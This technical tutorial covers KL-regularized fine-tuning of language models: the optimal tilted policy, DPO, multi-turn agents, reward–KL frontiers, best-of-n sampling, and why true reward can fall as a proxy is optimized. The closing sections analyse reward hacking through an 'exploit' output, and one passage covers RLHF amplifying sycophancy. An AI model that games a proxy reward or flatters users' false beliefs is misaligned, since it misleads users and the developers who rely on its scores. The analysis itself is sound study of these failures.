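For a given average reward, the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ is higher when the reward varies than when it is constant. Suppose the reference model's completions of one partial response always earn a reward of 0.5, while its completions of another earn 0 or 1 with equal probability. At $\beta = 0.5$, the desirabilities are 2.72 and 4.19. The optimal policy therefore shifts probability toward the second partial response, which makes sense because the policy also chooses the later tokens and can make the better ending more likely.

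The corresponding value in reward units is $V(s) = \beta \log z(s)$. It approaches the reference model's average reward when $\beta$ is very large and the highest reachable reward when $\beta$ is very small.

### A two-token example

Suppose the reference model writes strings of two letters, each a or b with probability 1/2. The reward is 1 for "ab" and 0 for the other three strings, and $\beta = 0.5$.

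The finished string "ab" has desirability $e^{2} = 7.39$, and the others have desirability 1. Working backward,

$$z(\text{a}) = \tfrac12(1) + \tfrac12(7.39) = 4.19, \qquad z(\text{b}) = 1, \qquad z(\text{start}) = \tfrac12(4.19) + \tfrac12(1) = 2.60.$$

The optimal policy writes a first with probability $0.5 \times 4.19/2.60 = 0.81$. After an a, it writes b with probability $0.5 \times 7.39/4.19 = 0.88$. If the first letter is b, both continuations earn the same reward, so the policy keeps the reference model's equal odds. Multiplying the first two probabilities gives "ab" a probability of 0.71, up from 0.25 under the reference model. Each of the other three strings has probability 0.096. The tilted formula gives the same numbers directly, since $0.25 \times 7.39/2.60 = 0.71$.

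This policy has an expected reward of 0.71 and a divergence of 0.47 nats from the reference model. Its objective is therefore about 0.48, which equals $\beta \log z(\text{start})$. The unchanged reference model has an objective of 0.25. A policy that always writes "ab" would get the full reward but diverge from the reference by $\log 4 = 1.39$ nats, for an objective of 0.31.

### What every other policy loses

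The agreement between 0.48 and $\beta\log z(\text{start})$ follows from an identity that covers all policies, optimal or not. To keep the formulas short, we write $z$ for $z(x)$ and leave out the arguments of the reward and the policies. Taking logarithms in the tilted formula and solving for the reward gives

$$r = \beta\Big(\log z + \log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big).$$

Now substitute this into the objective for one prompt:

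$$
\begin{aligned}
J(\pi) &= \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[r - \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big] \\
&= \beta\log z + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi}\Big] \\
&= \beta\log z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).
\end{aligned}
$$

The reference model's probabilities cancel in the second line. The first term in the last line does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The tilted distribution is therefore the unique optimum, and any other policy's objective is lower by $\beta$ times its divergence from that optimum. For the policy that always writes "ab", the divergence is $-\log 0.71 = 0.34$ nats, so the objective is $0.48 - 0.5\times 0.34 = 0.31$, as before.

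The penalty measures the policy's divergence from the reference model, and the loss measures its divergence from the tilted distribution. If a network can't represent the tilted distribution, it can at best minimize the loss. The identity also implies that no policy with the same or a smaller penalty has a higher expected reward than $\pi^*$, so the tilted distributions are a natural benchmark for the reward achievable at a given divergence from the reference model.

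### The Bayesian reading

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) applies the Bayesian reading of optimal control to language models. The reference model is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the likelihood, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. Training is then variational inference, which approximates a posterior by adjusting a simpler distribution to minimize a KL divergence. The objective divided by $\beta$ is the standard lower bound on the log evidence, $\log z(x)$.

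Rejection sampling can draw from the optimal policy without any training, because conditioning the reference model on acceptance gives that policy. In the example, the sampler draws strings from the reference model, always accepts "ab", and accepts any other string with probability $e^{-2} = 0.135$. It accepts about 35% of its draws, and 71% of the accepted strings are "ab".

Korbak and colleagues use this interpretation to explain why the objective needs a KL penalty. They stress that without it, the optimal policy would collapse onto the highest-scoring responses even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, so the collapse is a different problem from reward hacking. A language model is supposed to produce a range of outputs, but plain reward maximization has no term that encourages this diversity.

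They also separate the choice of target distribution from the method of approximating it. The target can be defined without a graded reward. For example, to stop a dialogue system from cursing, one can give every text with a curse word probability zero and rescale the rest, which leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. The target can also be approximated without RL, for example by filtering the outputs of an unchanged model or by using generative distributional control, which minimizes the KL divergence in the opposite direction. In a later thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak treats RLHF as a special case of a more general distribution-matching problem.

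From this, Korbak and colleagues conclude that RL is a poor framework for fine-tuning. They argue that RL without a KL term degenerates, whereas minimizing a divergence without RL works well. This is a good argument against plain reward maximization, but a much weaker one against KL-regularized control, which has the same optimum as the Bayesian problem, so no measurement of a fully optimized policy could distinguish the two descriptions. The control description also covers individual tokens, through $z(s)$, while Korbak and colleagues deliberately work only with whole sequences.

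In the Bayesian reading, the developer sets the strength of the evidence by choosing $\beta$, whereas in ordinary inference the likelihood comes from a model of how the data arose. Halving $\beta$ has the same effect as observing the same evidence twice. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choices such as the value of $\beta$. They also say that it doesn't yet explain why, in RLHF runs by Bai and colleagues, the expected reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

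### Reading a reward off a policy

Solving the tilted formula for the reward, as in the proof above, also gives the reward for which a given policy is optimal. Control theorists call finding this reward inverse optimal control. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes Dvijotham and Todorov's 2010 method for linearly solvable problems. They assumed the observed behavior was optimal and looked for the value function that made it most probable. This is a convex problem, and it avoids the usual need to solve a new control problem for each candidate reward.

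DPO applies the same inversion to preference data. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference between two rewards matters. Both responses in a comparison have the same prompt, so the term $\beta\log z(x)$, which nobody can compute, cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can report. For a policy $\pi_\theta$ with trainable weights $\theta$, let $g_\theta(y)$ be the log ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of the two models' probabilities for response $y$. The loss on one comparison is then

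$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(y_w) - g_\theta(y_l)\,]\big).$$

This is the usual reward-model loss, with $\beta g_\theta$ as the reward. In the two-letter example, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of "ab" by 2.84 and that of "aa" by 0.385. The ratio of these factors is 7.39, and $0.5\log 7.39 = 1$, which is the true difference in reward.

The inversion recovers the reward up to an additive term that depends only on the prompt. Comparisons can't determine this term, and it doesn't affect the optimal policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues prove that the log ratio can represent every reward up to this term, so DPO doesn't restrict which preferences the model can fit. The policy alone doesn't determine the reward's scale, however, because doubling $\beta$ for the same policy doubles the recovered reward.

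The gradient gives more weight to comparisons that the implicit reward gets wrong. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found that, in practice, training without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

In a follow-up, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From $r$ to $Q^\ast$*, carry the inversion down to single tokens. With a reward only at the end, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(k\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(k\mid s)} = V(sk) - V(s),$$

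where $V$ of a finished response is its reward. The log ratio of each token is the change in value that the token brings about. In the example, the string "ab" gets 0.24 for its first letter and 0.28 for its second. The string "aa" gets 0.24 and then −0.72, because the second letter throws away a good start. A string that begins with b gets −0.48 at once and zero afterward.

So a model trained on whole responses can in principle learn which tokens were responsible for the result. To look for this, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on Reddit summaries. They then altered a correct summary of a post about a job offer, raising the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and changing the entry-level job to a management position. The log ratios changed mainly at the altered words. The result is encouraging, but it is qualitative and based on a handful of examples.

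The probability of the preferred responses often falls during DPO training, which had puzzled users. Averaged over the reference model's outputs, the log ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, which starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first. If its outputs then resemble those responses, the average log-probability of the preferred responses has to fall too.

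The reference model can also be the policy in this inversion. The fine-tuning objective amounts to maximizing $r + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ plus a bonus for randomness, so the reference model's log-probabilities act as a second reward. Wang and colleagues show that if earlier training made the reference model optimal for some reward $r_0$, with a randomness bonus of the same strength $\beta$, then KL-regularized training optimizes the sum $r_0 + r$. Their robot simulations show that this can fail when the assumptions don't hold. In one simulation, a walker trained with the KL penalty averaged a total reward of about 4,000 on the combined task, compared with about 4,900 before fine-tuning, though both varied widely.

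### When the model does not write all the text

An agent alternates between writing messages and receiving replies, such as program output, a web page or a user's answer. The policy determines the probabilities of its own tokens but not those of the replies, so the noise now acts in a direction in which the control can't act, like the sideways gusts on the car with only an accelerator.

It is tempting to keep the old formula and tilt the distribution over whole trajectories, replies included. Write $m$ for the model's next message, $o$ for the reply and $P(o\mid s,m)$ for its true probability. Tilting trajectories amounts to using

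$$z(s) = \sum_m \pi_{\text{ref}}(m\mid s)\sum_o P(o\mid s,m)\,z(smo),$$

which is still linear but solves the wrong problem. It makes favorable replies more common than they really are. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows that the resulting values are too optimistic, since one excellent outcome can dominate the average even if it is unlikely, and that an agent acting on them seeks risk. In the words of *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018), this kind of inference assumes that the next state will "conspire" to make good outcomes more likely.

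Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, give the correct recursion. It takes an ordinary average over replies and an exponential average over the model's own messages:

$$Q(s,m) = \sum_o P(o\mid s,m)\,V(smo), \qquad V(s) = \beta\log\sum_m \pi_{\text{ref}}(m\mid s)\exp\big(Q(s,m)/\beta\big).$$

Here $Q(s,m)$ is the value of sending message $m$, and the optimal policy sends it with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(m\mid s)\exp(Q(s,m)/\beta)$. Substituting $V = \beta\log z$ shows what happens to the linearity:

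$$z(s) = \sum_m \pi_{\text{ref}}(m\mid s)\prod_o z(smo)^{P(o\mid s,m)}.$$

The sum over replies has become a product of powers, a geometric mean. The equation is linear only if each message has just one possible reply, which makes the exponent 1. Otherwise there is no path-integral formula, and solutions for different rewards can't be added to get new solutions.

Suppose that the model writes only the first letter of the two-letter string and a fair coin decides the second. Tilting still gives "ab" a probability of 0.71, which no policy can reach because the coin yields "b" only half the time. The correct values of "a" and "b" as first letters are 0.5 and 0, so the optimal policy writes "a" with probability 0.73, and "ab" appears 37% of the time. The best attainable objective is 0.31 rather than 0.48. Now suppose also that any string starting with "b" has reward 0.6 regardless of the coin,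 and that $\beta = 0.1$. Tilting gives a probability of 0.96 for writing "a" first, but the correct probability is 0.27. A policy that uses the tilted probabilities has an objective of 0.45, less than the reference model's 0.55.

A weaker form of the identity from the proof still holds. The objective equals $\beta\log z$, with $z$ from the trajectory formula, minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the tilted trajectories, but no policy can bring that divergence to zero. Levine and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) both describe the remedy of minimizing the divergence only over distributions that keep the true reply probabilities. This leads back to the mixed recursion.

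DPO runs into the same difficulty. If one puts the probabilities of whole trajectories into its loss, the reply probabilities cancel, leaving the log ratios of the model's own tokens. Xiong and colleagues show that the true reward difference also contains a luck term for each trajectory, the sum over replies of

$$V(smo) - \mathbb{E}_{o'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,m)}\big[V(smo')\big].$$

In the first coin example, the model wrote the same letter in "ab" and "aa", so the loss predicts a 50% preference between them, whereas the Bradley–Terry model gives 73%. Training cannot account for this difference through the model's own tokens.

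For the mathematics agents that Xiong and colleagues trained, the luck term is zero because the code the model writes determines what the interpreter returns. Their method raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from 77.5% to 83.9% on grade-school problems and from 46.1% to 51.2% on competition problems. For conversations with a person or another language model, they say the loss is biased and suggest estimating the luck term with a separate value network.

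Tilting whole trajectories does make sense for an agent that can run many copies of the task and discard the unlucky ones. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) do this in *Agentic Monte Carlo* with models that they can reach only through an interface and so can't fine-tune. They treat the environment's transitions as part of the reference policy, run 15 trajectories in parallel, and at chosen steps drop unpromising ones and duplicate promising ones. On a simulated shopping task, the best trajectory from GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.49 on average, compared with 0.40 for the best of 15 independent runs. On a crafting game with GPT-5.1, the method did worse than independent runs, scoring 0.79 against 0.89, possibly because it pruned trajectories that would have succeeded. An agent in a live conversation can't rerun the user's replies, so it needs the mixed recursion.

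## How much reward a given KL divergence can buy

As $\beta$ falls from very large values toward zero, the corresponding tilted distribution moves from the reference model toward the highest-scoring responses, and both its expected reward and its KL divergence from the reference model rise. No policy with the same divergence has a higher expected reward. The relationship between expected reward and divergence for these tilted distributions depends only on how rewards are distributed under the reference model.

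### Moving along the path

It is easier to index the path by $\eta = 1/\beta$, which is zero at the reference model. (Many papers write $\beta$ for this inverse.) For a single prompt, define the log-partition function

$$\psi(\eta) = \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\eta r(y)}\big],$$

which is the $\log z(x)$ of the previous section. The tilted distribution is then $\pi_\eta(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)-\psi(\eta)}$. Differentiating $\psi$ once gives the expected proxy reward, and differentiating again gives its variance:

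$$\psi'(\eta) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r\,e^{\eta r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{\eta r}]} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[r], \qquad \psi''(\eta) = \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\eta}(r).$$

The log ratio of $\pi_\eta$ to the reference model is $\eta r - \psi(\eta)$, and averaging it over $\pi_\eta$ gives the divergence, $\mathrm{KL} = \eta\psi'(\eta) - \psi(\eta)$. When we differentiate this, the two $\psi'$ terms cancel. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) uses the same short calculation to prove that the divergence never falls as $\eta$ grows. The two rates are

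$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{d\eta} = \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\eta}(r), \qquad \frac{d\,\mathrm{KL}}{d\eta} = \eta\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\eta}(r),$$

and dividing one by the other leaves $d\,\mathbb{E}[r]/d\,\mathrm{KL} = 1/\eta = \beta$. So $\beta$ is the slope of reward against KL divergence at the optimum. In the two-letter example, raising $\eta$ from 2 to 2.1 adds 0.020 to the expected reward and 0.041 nats to the divergence. The ratio is 0.49, between the two values of $\beta$, 0.5 and 0.476.

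To compare the path with an arbitrary policy $\pi$, we can rearrange the previous section's identity for the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\eta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_\eta).$$

If $\pi$ is no further from the reference model than $\pi_\eta$ is, both terms on the right are nonnegative, so the path is the reward–KL frontier, the highest expected proxy reward attainable at each KL divergence. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that the solution at each divergence is unique and that near-optimal policies must resemble it. If a policy stays within the same KL limit and its reward is within $\epsilon$ of the frontier, it is at most $\epsilon/\beta$ nats from the tilted distribution.

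The frontier is concave because its slope $\beta$ falls as the divergence grows. If there is a best response, the frontier ends where the policy gives only top-scoring responses, since more divergence can't raise the reward. In the two-letter example, this happens at $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ nats.

### The square-root law

Suppose the reference model's rewards follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then $\psi(\eta) = \eta\mu + \eta^2\sigma^2/2$, and the formulas above give

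$$\text{gain} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{gain} = \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}},$$

where the gain is the increase in expected reward over the reference model. Tilting shifts the whole Gaussian upward and leaves its width alone.

With $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gain is 2 and the divergence is 2 nats. The average response then scores higher than about 98% of the reference model's responses. Halving $\beta$ to 0.25 doubles the gain to 4 but quadruples the divergence to 8 nats.

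When many prompts share one $\beta$, the same law holds on average, with $\sigma^2$ replaced by its average over prompts. The divergence is larger for prompts whose responses differ more in reward. At $\beta = 0.5$, it is 2 nats for a prompt with $\sigma = 1$ and 0.5 nats for one with $\sigma = 0.5$.

Other rewards follow the law near the start of the path. For small $\eta$ the gain is about $\eta\sigma^2$ and the divergence about $\eta^2\sigma^2/2$, whatever the shape of the distribution, provided $\psi$ is finite there. Further along, the shape matters, but the law survives as an upper bound if the tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. The exact condition, called sub-Gaussian, is

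$$\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{t(r-\mu)}\big] \le \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2} \quad\text{for every } t.$$

Here $\sigma$ can be larger than the actual standard deviation. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved the bound for language-model fine-tuning, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use a version of the proof that takes two lines. It starts from the entropy inequality, which holds for any function $f$ and any policy $\pi$:

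$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f] \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{f}].$$

This is just the statement that no policy beats the optimal objective, with $f$ as the reward and $\beta = 1$. Setting $f = t(r-\mu)$ and dividing by $t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mu \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$.

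The bound holds for every policy, so a better training algorithm can't exceed it. Exceeding it requires a different distribution of rewards under the reference model, and if the tails are heavy enough, the bound no longer holds. Any reward confined to a range of width $R$ satisfies the condition with $\sigma = R/2$, so its gain is at most $R\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. In the two-letter example at $\beta = 0.5$, this bound is 0.48 and the actual gain is 0.46.

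The bound could explain the square-root growth that Korbak and colleagues left unexplained, though measurements support this only loosely. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimized against proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They found that the proxy score eventually grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, but they could not find a formula that fit the proxy scores well over the whole range. A run's reward can also grow in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ while staying well below the frontier, if its constant of proportionality is smaller than $\sigma\sqrt2$.

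### Best-of-n on the same axes

Best-of-n sampling raises the reward without any training. It draws $n$ responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

Let $u$ be a response's quantile, the fraction of the reference model's responses that score no higher. If there are no ties, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference model. The best of $n$ draws has a quantile below $u$ only if all $n$ draws do, which has probability $u^n$. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of a response at quantile $u$ by $n u^{n-1}$, and its divergence is

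$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The reward's distribution has dropped out of the formula. With Gaussian rewards of standard deviation 1, the comparison with the frontier is as follows.

| $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | Best-of-n gain | Frontier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

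Best-of-n gets more than 90% of the possible gain throughout, but the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the divergence. Gao and colleagues needed $n = 60{,}000$ to reach 10 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the KL formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the divergence can't exceed $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The error comes from drawing the same output more than once, so it is small for long texts. By the paper's bound, if no response has a probability above one in 100,000, the formula is off by less than 0.005 nats at $n = 16$. Mroueh proved that the formula is exact when rewards are continuous and each response has a different reward.

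Ties also matter when a reward only marks answers right or wrong. In the two-letter example, best-of-4 produces "ab" 68% of the time at a divergence of 0.41 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. This policy lies exactly on the frontier, at $\beta = 0.54$, because with two reward values, any policy that multiplies the probability of every right answer by one factor and of every wrong answer by a smaller one is a tilted distribution.

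The factor $n u^{n-1}$ is proportional to $\exp((n-1)\log u)$, so best-of-n is exactly optimal for the reward $\log u$ at $\beta = 1/(n-1)$. It is optimal for the original reward only if that reward is a linear function of $\log u$. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves the equivalent condition for continuous rewards, which is that the reward has a maximum and the distance below it follows an exponential distribution.

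Best-of-n can do much worse when ranks are a poor guide to rewards. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three outputs, with probabilities 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 has an expected reward of 0.24 at a KL divergence of 0.42 nats, while the frontier at that divergence has an expected reward of 0.32. Best-of-4 makes the middle output two and a half times as likely, although that output is only slightly better than the worst one. Best-of-n approaches the frontier only at around $n = 50$.

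Yang and colleagues proved that the two methods agree in the limit of long outputs, for a toy model whose tokens are independent and whose reward is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended this result to models where each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. In both cases, $n$ grows exponentially with length, and the divergence per token between the two distributions vanishes, though the total divergence may not.

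### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n also draws $n$ responses from the reference model, but then picks one at random, choosing response $i$ with probability

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(r_i/\beta)}{\sum_{j=1}^n \exp(r_j/\beta)}.$$

As $\beta$ goes to zero, this method becomes ordinary best-of-n, and for very large $\beta$ it returns a typical response of the reference model. If $\beta$ is fixed and $n$ grows, its output distribution converges to the tilted distribution. The method uses the importance sampling from the earlier section on control, then draws one of the weighted samples.

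*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves how fast it converges. For rewards between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{n,\beta}\big) \le \frac{1}{n}\sinh^2\Big(\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big),$$

where $\pi_{n,\beta}$ is the distribution of the chosen response. At $\beta = 0.5$, 16 responses guarantee a divergence below 0.09 nats. At $\beta = 0.1$ the same guarantee takes about 64,000. The $1/n$ rate can't be improved in general, and the relative shortfall in expected reward shrinks at least as fast.

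Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the divergence from the reference model instead. For rewards between 0 and $R$, it is at most

$$\log\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-R/\beta}}.$$

This limit does not depend on how likely good responses are. In the two-letter example with $\beta = 0.5$ and $n = 16$, it allows 1.66 nats. In *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) have since proved that soft best-of-n is never further from the reference model than the tilted distribution is. This lowers the limit in the example to 0.47 nats. They also give an upper bound that one can estimate from the weights alone, by averaging $\log n$ minus the entropy of the $w_i$ over repeated batches. This bound exceeds the tilted distribution's divergence by at most $\log 2$.

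In best-of-Poisson sampling, the number of draws is one plus a Poisson random variable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) found that if rewards are uniformly distributed, the method's KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats above that of the tilted distribution with the same expected reward. Replacing scores with their quantiles makes any continuous reward uniform, but the method is then near-optimal for the quantile, which may not be what the developer cares about.

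### Policies below the frontier

Trained policies need not lie on the frontier. Take any policy $\pi$ and let $\pi_\eta$ be the tilted distribution with the same expected reward. The left-hand side of the comparison formula above is then zero, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\eta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_\eta).$$

The first term is the smallest divergence that can produce this reward. The second is divergence that contributed nothing to it.

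The second term can easily be the larger one. Suppose the reference model opens one response in 1,000 with a certain greeting, the reward doesn't depend on greetings, and training happens to make the policy always use it. This adds $\log 1000 = 6.9$ nats to the KL divergence without increasing the reward. On the Gaussian frontier, 6.9 nats would raise the expected reward by 3.7 standard deviations.

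A measured KL divergence therefore limits how much reward a policy can have gained, but doesn't show how hard training has optimized the reward. At 10 nats, a policy with Gaussian rewards may have gained anything up to 4.5 standard deviations. Behavior can also change a lot with only a small divergence. Raising the frequency of a rare type of response from 0.1% to 5% takes just 0.15 nats.

Gao and colleagues saw the effect when they compared best-of-n with PPO, which they ran mostly without a KL penalty. PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward, and its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Adding a penalty raised the proxy reward reached at a given divergence, as expected if the penalty discourages changes that don't affect the reward. They concluded that KL divergence gives clean trends within one method but is not a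 fair way to compare methods. PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike when they plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward.

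## Why true reward rises and then falls

As $\beta$ falls, the expected proxy reward of the tilted distribution can only rise. The expected true reward may rise, fall, or rise and then fall, depending on how the two rewards vary together among the outputs the policy currently produces.

### The covariance formula

Let $g(y)$ be the true reward of a response and $r(y)$ its proxy reward, and again write $\eta = 1/\beta$. Along the path, the log-probability of a response changes at the rate $r(y) - \psi'(\eta)$, which is its score minus the current average score. The expected true reward therefore changes at the rate

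$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[g] = \sum_y g(y)\,\pi_\eta(y)\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[r]\big) = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\eta}(g, r).$$

Setting $g = r$ recovers the variance formula of the previous section. The true reward rises while outputs that score higher on the proxy tend to be better, and it starts to fall exactly when the covariance becomes negative. The covariance is taken under the current policy, so a proxy that tracks quality well on the reference model's outputs can still fail once the policy has moved away from that model.

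Dividing by the rate at which the proxy reward grows gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[g]}{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\eta}(g,r)}{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\eta}(r)},$$

which is the slope of the least-squares line that predicts true reward from proxy reward. If the slope is 0.5, the next small gain in proxy reward brings half as much true reward. With many prompts and one $\beta$, the rate of change is the average of the covariances within each prompt. A reward model that scores all answers to easy prompts higher than all answers to hard ones does no damage by this.

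Nothing in the derivation requires $g$ to be a reward. It could be the length of a response, or an indicator of whether the response agrees with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this to study models that endorse a user's false belief. They give the total change since the start of the path as a covariance under the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(g,\, e^{\eta r})}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{\eta r}]}.$$

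If each response either shows a behavior or doesn't, the behavior becomes more common when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher among responses that show it than among those that don't. For large $\beta$, this is roughly a comparison of average scores. For small $\beta$, a few very high scores can dominate the average, so a behavior that scores worse on average can still become more common. For best-of-n, Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in the average of $g$ is $n$ times the covariance of $g$ with $u^{n-1}$, where $u$ is the response's quantile.

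### Errors that never cause a fall

Tilting multiplies the probabilities of all responses with the same score by the same factor. It therefore changes how often each score occurs, but not the average quality of the responses at that score, $m(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g \mid r = s]$. If $m$ never decreases, the covariance can't be negative, so true reward can fall only if average quality decreases over some range of scores. The same condition applies to best-of-n, which also selects by score alone.

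Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus an error, and the two are jointly Gaussian under the reference model. Tilting then shifts their means and leaves their variances and covariance unchanged, so the rate of change is constant. If $\sigma_g$ is the standard deviation of the true reward and $\rho$ its correlation with the proxy,

$$\text{true gain} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,r)}{\beta} = \rho\,\sigma_g\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

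For positive $\rho$, each further nat adds less true reward than the one before, but the true reward never falls. For example, let the proxy reward be the sum of the true reward and an independent error, each with standard deviation 1. At 2 nats the proxy reward has gained 2.83 and the true reward 1.41, and at 8 nats both gains have doubled. Error makes up half of the proxy reward's gain at any number of nats.

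This is the mild form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant call this form regressional Goodhart. It occurs because selecting for a noisy score partly selects for the noise. Gao and colleagues prove that when the true reward is Gaussian and the noise is independent and Gaussian, the expected true reward rises linearly with the proxy score. They conclude that this kind of noise can't explain the falls in true reward they measured.

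Independent errors do not make the true reward fall, even if the distributions are not Gaussian. If $r = g + \varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon$ independent of $g$, the factor $e^{\eta r}$ splits into $e^{\eta g}e^{\eta\varepsilon}$, so $g$ and $\varepsilon$ stay independent along the path. The covariance of $g$ with $r$ is then the variance of $g$, which is never negative. The argument assumes that the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is finite, which heavy-tailed errors can violate. If that average is finite, a fall requires errors that depend on quality, with some poor outputs receiving scores that are far too high.

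### A rare output with a high score

Three possible outputs are enough to produce a rise and a fall.

| | Ordinary | Good | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.9 | 0.0999 | 0.0001 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| True reward | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Under the reference model, the proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.99, because the exploit appears only once in 10,000 outputs. The tilted distributions are as follows.

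| $\beta$ | KL (nats) | P(good) | P(exploit) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 10% | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 23% | 0.2% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 1.08 | 53% | 8% | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 3.54 | 47% | 37% | 1.59 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 6.48 | 24% | 72% | 2.40 | −0.48 |

At first, tilting mostly moves probability from ordinary outputs to good ones. It multiplies the exploit's weight by $e^{3/\beta}$ and that of good outputs by only $e^{1/\beta}$, but the exploit starts with so little probability that this hardly matters. The covariance reaches zero at $\beta \approx 0.41$, where the exploit has a probability of 6.5% and the true reward peaks at just over 0.45. By $\beta = 0.3$, the whole improvement in true reward is gone, although the proxy reward has doubled since $\beta = 0.4$.

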